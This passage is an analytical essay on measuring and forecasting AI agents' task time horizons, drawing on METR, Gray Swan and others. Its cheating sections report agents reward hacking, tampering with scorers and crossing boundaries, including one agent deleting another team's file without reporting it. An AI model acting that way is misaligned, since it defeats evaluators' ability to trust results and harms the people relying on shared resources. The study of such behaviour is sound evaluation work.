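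### Claiming success that the agent has not earned

A wrong submission does not show whether the agent knew it was wrong, so identifying cheating requires separate evidence. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a search through models' written reasoning for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grader. METR concluded that the models knew users would not want this and did it anyway. Cheating also inflates time-horizon estimates if the grader accepts the result.

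In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The test counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. The figures below for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

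| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are too large to treat cheating as a fixed property of AI agents. The exact rates depend on Gray Swan's choice of scenarios, so they don't measure how often each model cheats in ordinary use.

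The tracker measures cheating, not carelessness. An agent that submits an untested program believing it works has not cheated, even if the program fails. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% therefore does not show how often it submits unchecked work. Cheating and carelessness can be hard to tell apart in practice. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This could be a deliberate shortcut or a failure to check who needed the file.

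## How the failure modes bear on the time-horizon trend and forecasts

Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, reason logically and use tools. The 63 labelled runs allow a rough check on part of this claim. On METR's HCAST tasks, GPT-4 1106 failed about 70% of its runs and o1 about 46%. Multiplying each label's share of a model's failures by that model's failure rate gives the following estimates of the label's share of all attempts.

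| Outcome | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 30% | 54% |
| Repeating failed actions | 27% | 3% |
| Premature task abandonment | 18% | 23% |
| Incorrect mental math or reasoning | 14% | 10% |
| Poor planning or tool choice | 9% | 9% |
| Other | 2% | 1% |

Repetition fell by about 24 percentage points, as much as the success rate rose. Abandonment became slightly more common even though o1 failed much less often overall. METR did not make this calculation, and it holds only if the labelled runs are typical of failures on HCAST. Given sampling error alone, repetition could have fallen by anywhere from about 12 to 37 points, and the change in abandonment could be anywhere from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 18.

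The table also can't show that fewer loops caused the extra successes. An agent that stops looping may still fail in another way, and o1 may have passed some tasks because it reasoned better from the start and never got stuck. The estimates fit METR's claim about adapting to mistakes, but they aren't evidence that o1 was better at checking its work.

### How recovery lengthens the horizon

A simple model shows why recovery could matter so much. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on each step with probability e and recovers from each mistake with probability r. Only an unrecovered mistake ruins the run, and the chance of one is e(1 − r) per step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through n of them is:

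P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

An agent that makes an error on 2% of steps and never recovers will complete a task of about 34 steps half the time. If it recovers from half its errors, it can complete a task of about 69 steps at the same success rate, and if it recovers from nine in ten, about 346 steps.

The length is roughly 0.69 divided by e(1 − r), so halving the share of mistakes that go uncorrected doubles it. Raising r from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore helps as much as raising it from zero to 0.5. o1's horizon was about 4.6 times GPT-4 1106's. If human time is proportional to an agent's steps and only recovery changed, an increase in r from 0.5 to 0.89 would be enough. (The 30.5% recovery rate that Rahman and colleagues measured is not an estimate of r, because it also depends on whatever went wrong after the first mistake.)

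A check before submission can also lengthen the horizon. In the earlier example, a check exposes 80% of errors and the agent repairs half of those. If the agent runs this check once, at the end, and has no other way to recover, the check rescues 40% of the runs that would otherwise fail. The agent then succeeds half the time even if only one run in six is right before the check. With a 2% error rate per step, the chance of a flawless run falls to one in six at about 89 steps. Without the check, the agent's success rate would fall to half at about 34 steps. The calculation assumes the check works as well on long tasks as on short ones, which is doubtful.

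### Testing the constant hazard rate

The model treats every step as equally risky. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a similar explanation for METR's data, in which an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning it is equally likely to fail in each unit of task length. Its chance of success would be 50% at its 50% horizon, 25% at twice that length and 12.5% at three times. Its 80% horizon would be about 3.1 times shorter than its 50% horizon (ln(0.5)/ln(0.8)), but Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter.

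Agents therefore fail more on short tasks, or less on long ones, than a constant hazard rate predicts. Variation between tasks could produce this pattern. If each task has a constant hazard rate, but half the tasks are ten times as risky per minute as the other half, the 80% horizon for the whole set is about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The ratio depends on how METR fits its curve, which weakens this test. In a 2026 analysis of its modelling choices, METR found that a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve too shallow, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR counted every Claude Opus 4.6 run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its record had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

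GPT-5's results are harder to reconcile with a constant hazard rate. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Under a constant hazard rate, its chance of succeeding all six times would be about 1 in 15 even on the shortest of these tasks, and its chance of failing all six would be about 1 in 22 even on the longest. Whether GPT-5 succeeds evidently depends more on the particular task than on the accumulation of random slips.

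*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) provides further evidence against a constant hazard rate. Fithian reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost linearly with that logarithm elsewhere. Under a constant hazard rate, an agent that succeeds on 90% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only about 21% of 30-minute tasks.

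Fithian's result also affects the comparison between GPT-4 1106 and o1. Their horizons, about 8.5 and 39 minutes, lie mostly within or just above the flat region. A modest improvement in ability could therefore have produced much of the fourfold increase in horizon, so the fall in repetition needn't explain a fourfold improvement in ability.

### Other reasons why long tasks are harder

Accumulated errors are only one possible reason that agents fail longer tasks more often. Longer tasks also tend to be less well defined. A person can specify a one-minute database query almost completely, but a day-long software project involves many design choices that tests don't determine. An agent with poor judgment could fail such a project on every attempt without repeating a command or stopping early.

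Missing expertise would also produce consistent failure. METR's long tasks can't consist of many separate short ones, and many are specialised problems in cryptography or machine learning. An agent that doesn't know a necessary technique may loop or give up, and labelling the failure as looping or giving up would then describe only how the run ended, not the missing knowledge that caused it. Current models know a great deal about these fields, though, so this explanation seems more likely for work outside METR's tasks.

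Models may also have had little training on long runs. Developers can make short training tasks more cheaply and fit more of them into the same computing budget, so an agent's transcripts may be much longer in use than in training. Self-conditioning, in which past errors make new ones more likely, would make this worse. The risk of failure would then grow during a run, whereas a constant hazard rate assumes that it stays the same.

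Agents may also manage time and resources badly. A short script needs little planning, but on an eight-hour machine-learning problem the agent must decide how long to pursue an approach and when to switch its remaining computing time to something else. This weakness comes closest to explaining both of METR's failure modes, since an agent that judges its progress poorly could persist with a hopeless method or stop while a better one was still available.

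These explanations call for different remedies. More attempts help with random slips, and better stopping rules help with poor management, but neither supplies missing knowledge. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results point more to poor judgment or missing expertise than to random slips. They could also come from a recovery fault that appears only on certain tasks, such as those that give the agent no usable feedback.

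### Extrapolating the trend

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Extending the trend, they forecast that AI would reach a horizon of one month (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031, with a central date of mid-2029.

A constant error in the horizon affects such a forecast less than one might expect. If every horizon were ten times too long, the true date would be 3.3 doublings later than forecast, or a little under two years if each doubling takes 207 days. If growth slows, the error increases with the length of the forecast, because every later doubling takes longer.

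The effect of these failure modes on the trend depends on how they change with task length. If agents submit unchecked work at a similar rate on tasks of all lengths, this lowers the horizon but needn't slow its growth. The 80% horizon was much shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. If checking becomes harder or more important as tasks lengthen, growth could slow. METR found no such slowdown on its messier tasks, but those were still far tidier than much real work.

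The trend has accelerated. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth per year. It predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of developers' spending on computing power. In November, METR published new estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. This is close to the earlier rate, so the predicted slowdown had not arrived.

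A 167-hour work month is about two doublings beyond a 40-hour week. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach a one-month time horizon around mid-2027. At the old rate of one doubling every 207 days, it would get there in early 2028, which is still earlier than the range METR gave in 2025.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate could still be biased if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, because their times would make those tasks look too short.

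Evidence on the longest tasks is especially limited. In the January 2026 suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. It considered the suite's measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The November suite includes much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of their human times are also estimates.

### Judgment and cheating

For the November update, METR also tested models on work without quick feedback. It asked them to design AI evaluations, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

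Models are improving at evaluation design. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on it, whereas every model a year earlier was clearly below the bar. But METR has too few judgment tasks to predict how quickly models will improve on them. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so the rapid progress on tasks with automatic scoring may not carry over to judgment tasks.

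Automatic scoring also makes the horizon sensitive to cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs that may exploit the task or grader. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. Their decisions can change the estimate a lot because recent models' success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. With that slope, counting enough cheated runs as successes to raise the success rate near the horizon from 50% to 60% would roughly double the estimated horizon.

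If counting cheated runs as successes doubled every model's measured time horizon, the forecast date would move earlier by only one doubling time. Counting those runs would also make the trend look faster than it is if newer models cheat more.

### Cotra's forecasts

In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra (2026) described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* how quickly events had overtaken the January forecast.

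That estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra also looked at the individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. Cotra raised the guess for the end of 2026 to more than 100 hours. Faisal reports a figure of about a week for November, which is above the January forecast's median and close to its 80th percentile, but well below the revised guess. The later measurement uses different tasks, so we can't use it to tell which forecast was better.

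Cotra argues that agents could take on still longer work because large projects can be divided up. Debugging one failing test is hard to share among several people, but a month-long software project usually has parts that different people can build. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour pieces, a team of them might make progress on projects of almost any size, with some agents managing and others doing the work.

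How well this works depends heavily on how reliably checks catch bad work. Suppose a project has ten pieces and an agent gets each one right half the time. Without checks, the chance that all ten are right is about 1 in 1,000. If a check catches 80% of the bad pieces and the agents redo them until they pass, the chance rises to about 16%. If the check catches 99%, the chance is about 90%. These figures assume that the check never rejects good work and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. The second assumption is optimistic, because GPT-5 failed some tasks consistently.

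Cotra cites a browser and a C compiler as examples of very long software tasks that agents have already done, though imperfectly. Both have unusually precise specifications. Cotra doubts that dividing the work into parts will fully work for projects with less precise specifications, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

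### Evidence from inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam, a writer and investor, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the extrapolations are already far too high. He compares them with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. The extrapolations convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into a METR-style horizon. At 80% success, these horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal gives Naam's internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google.

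The OpenAI data look much less discouraging at a lower success rate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. This would put the 50% horizon for such tasks at roughly two hours or more. The agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Engineers can usually run and time such code, so a lack of feedback does not obviously explain the failures.

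Some of the gap may arise because the task lengths are based on different people's working speeds. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code, and that AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect the speed of its own staff, 16 minutes of their work could take a contractor between 80 minutes and nearly five hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to roughly twofold to sevenfold.

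Critics have also told Naam that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. This could matter a great deal at 80% reliability, because if one task in five were impossible, no agent could succeed more than 80% of the time, however short the other tasks were. The problem is probably smaller in METR's suite, where people have completed most tasks under timed conditions, though few of the longest. Naam's critics also question the use of the Epoch index and suggest that Anthropic, which has published less internal data, may be far ahead.

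Naam's claim about growth matters more for forecasts. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR extrapolation predicts. If that continued, the gap would keep widening, and no constant correction could fix the forecasts. Four months is a short period, though, and staff may assign harder work as models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports Naam's view of current ability. Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

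Other recent evidence suggests that AI is speeding up research despite these failures. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

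This acceleration can happen even if internal horizons are short. An agent that fails half its two-hour tasks can still save time if researchers can quickly spot and discard the failures. Full automation is harder because the agents would have to find those failures themselves.
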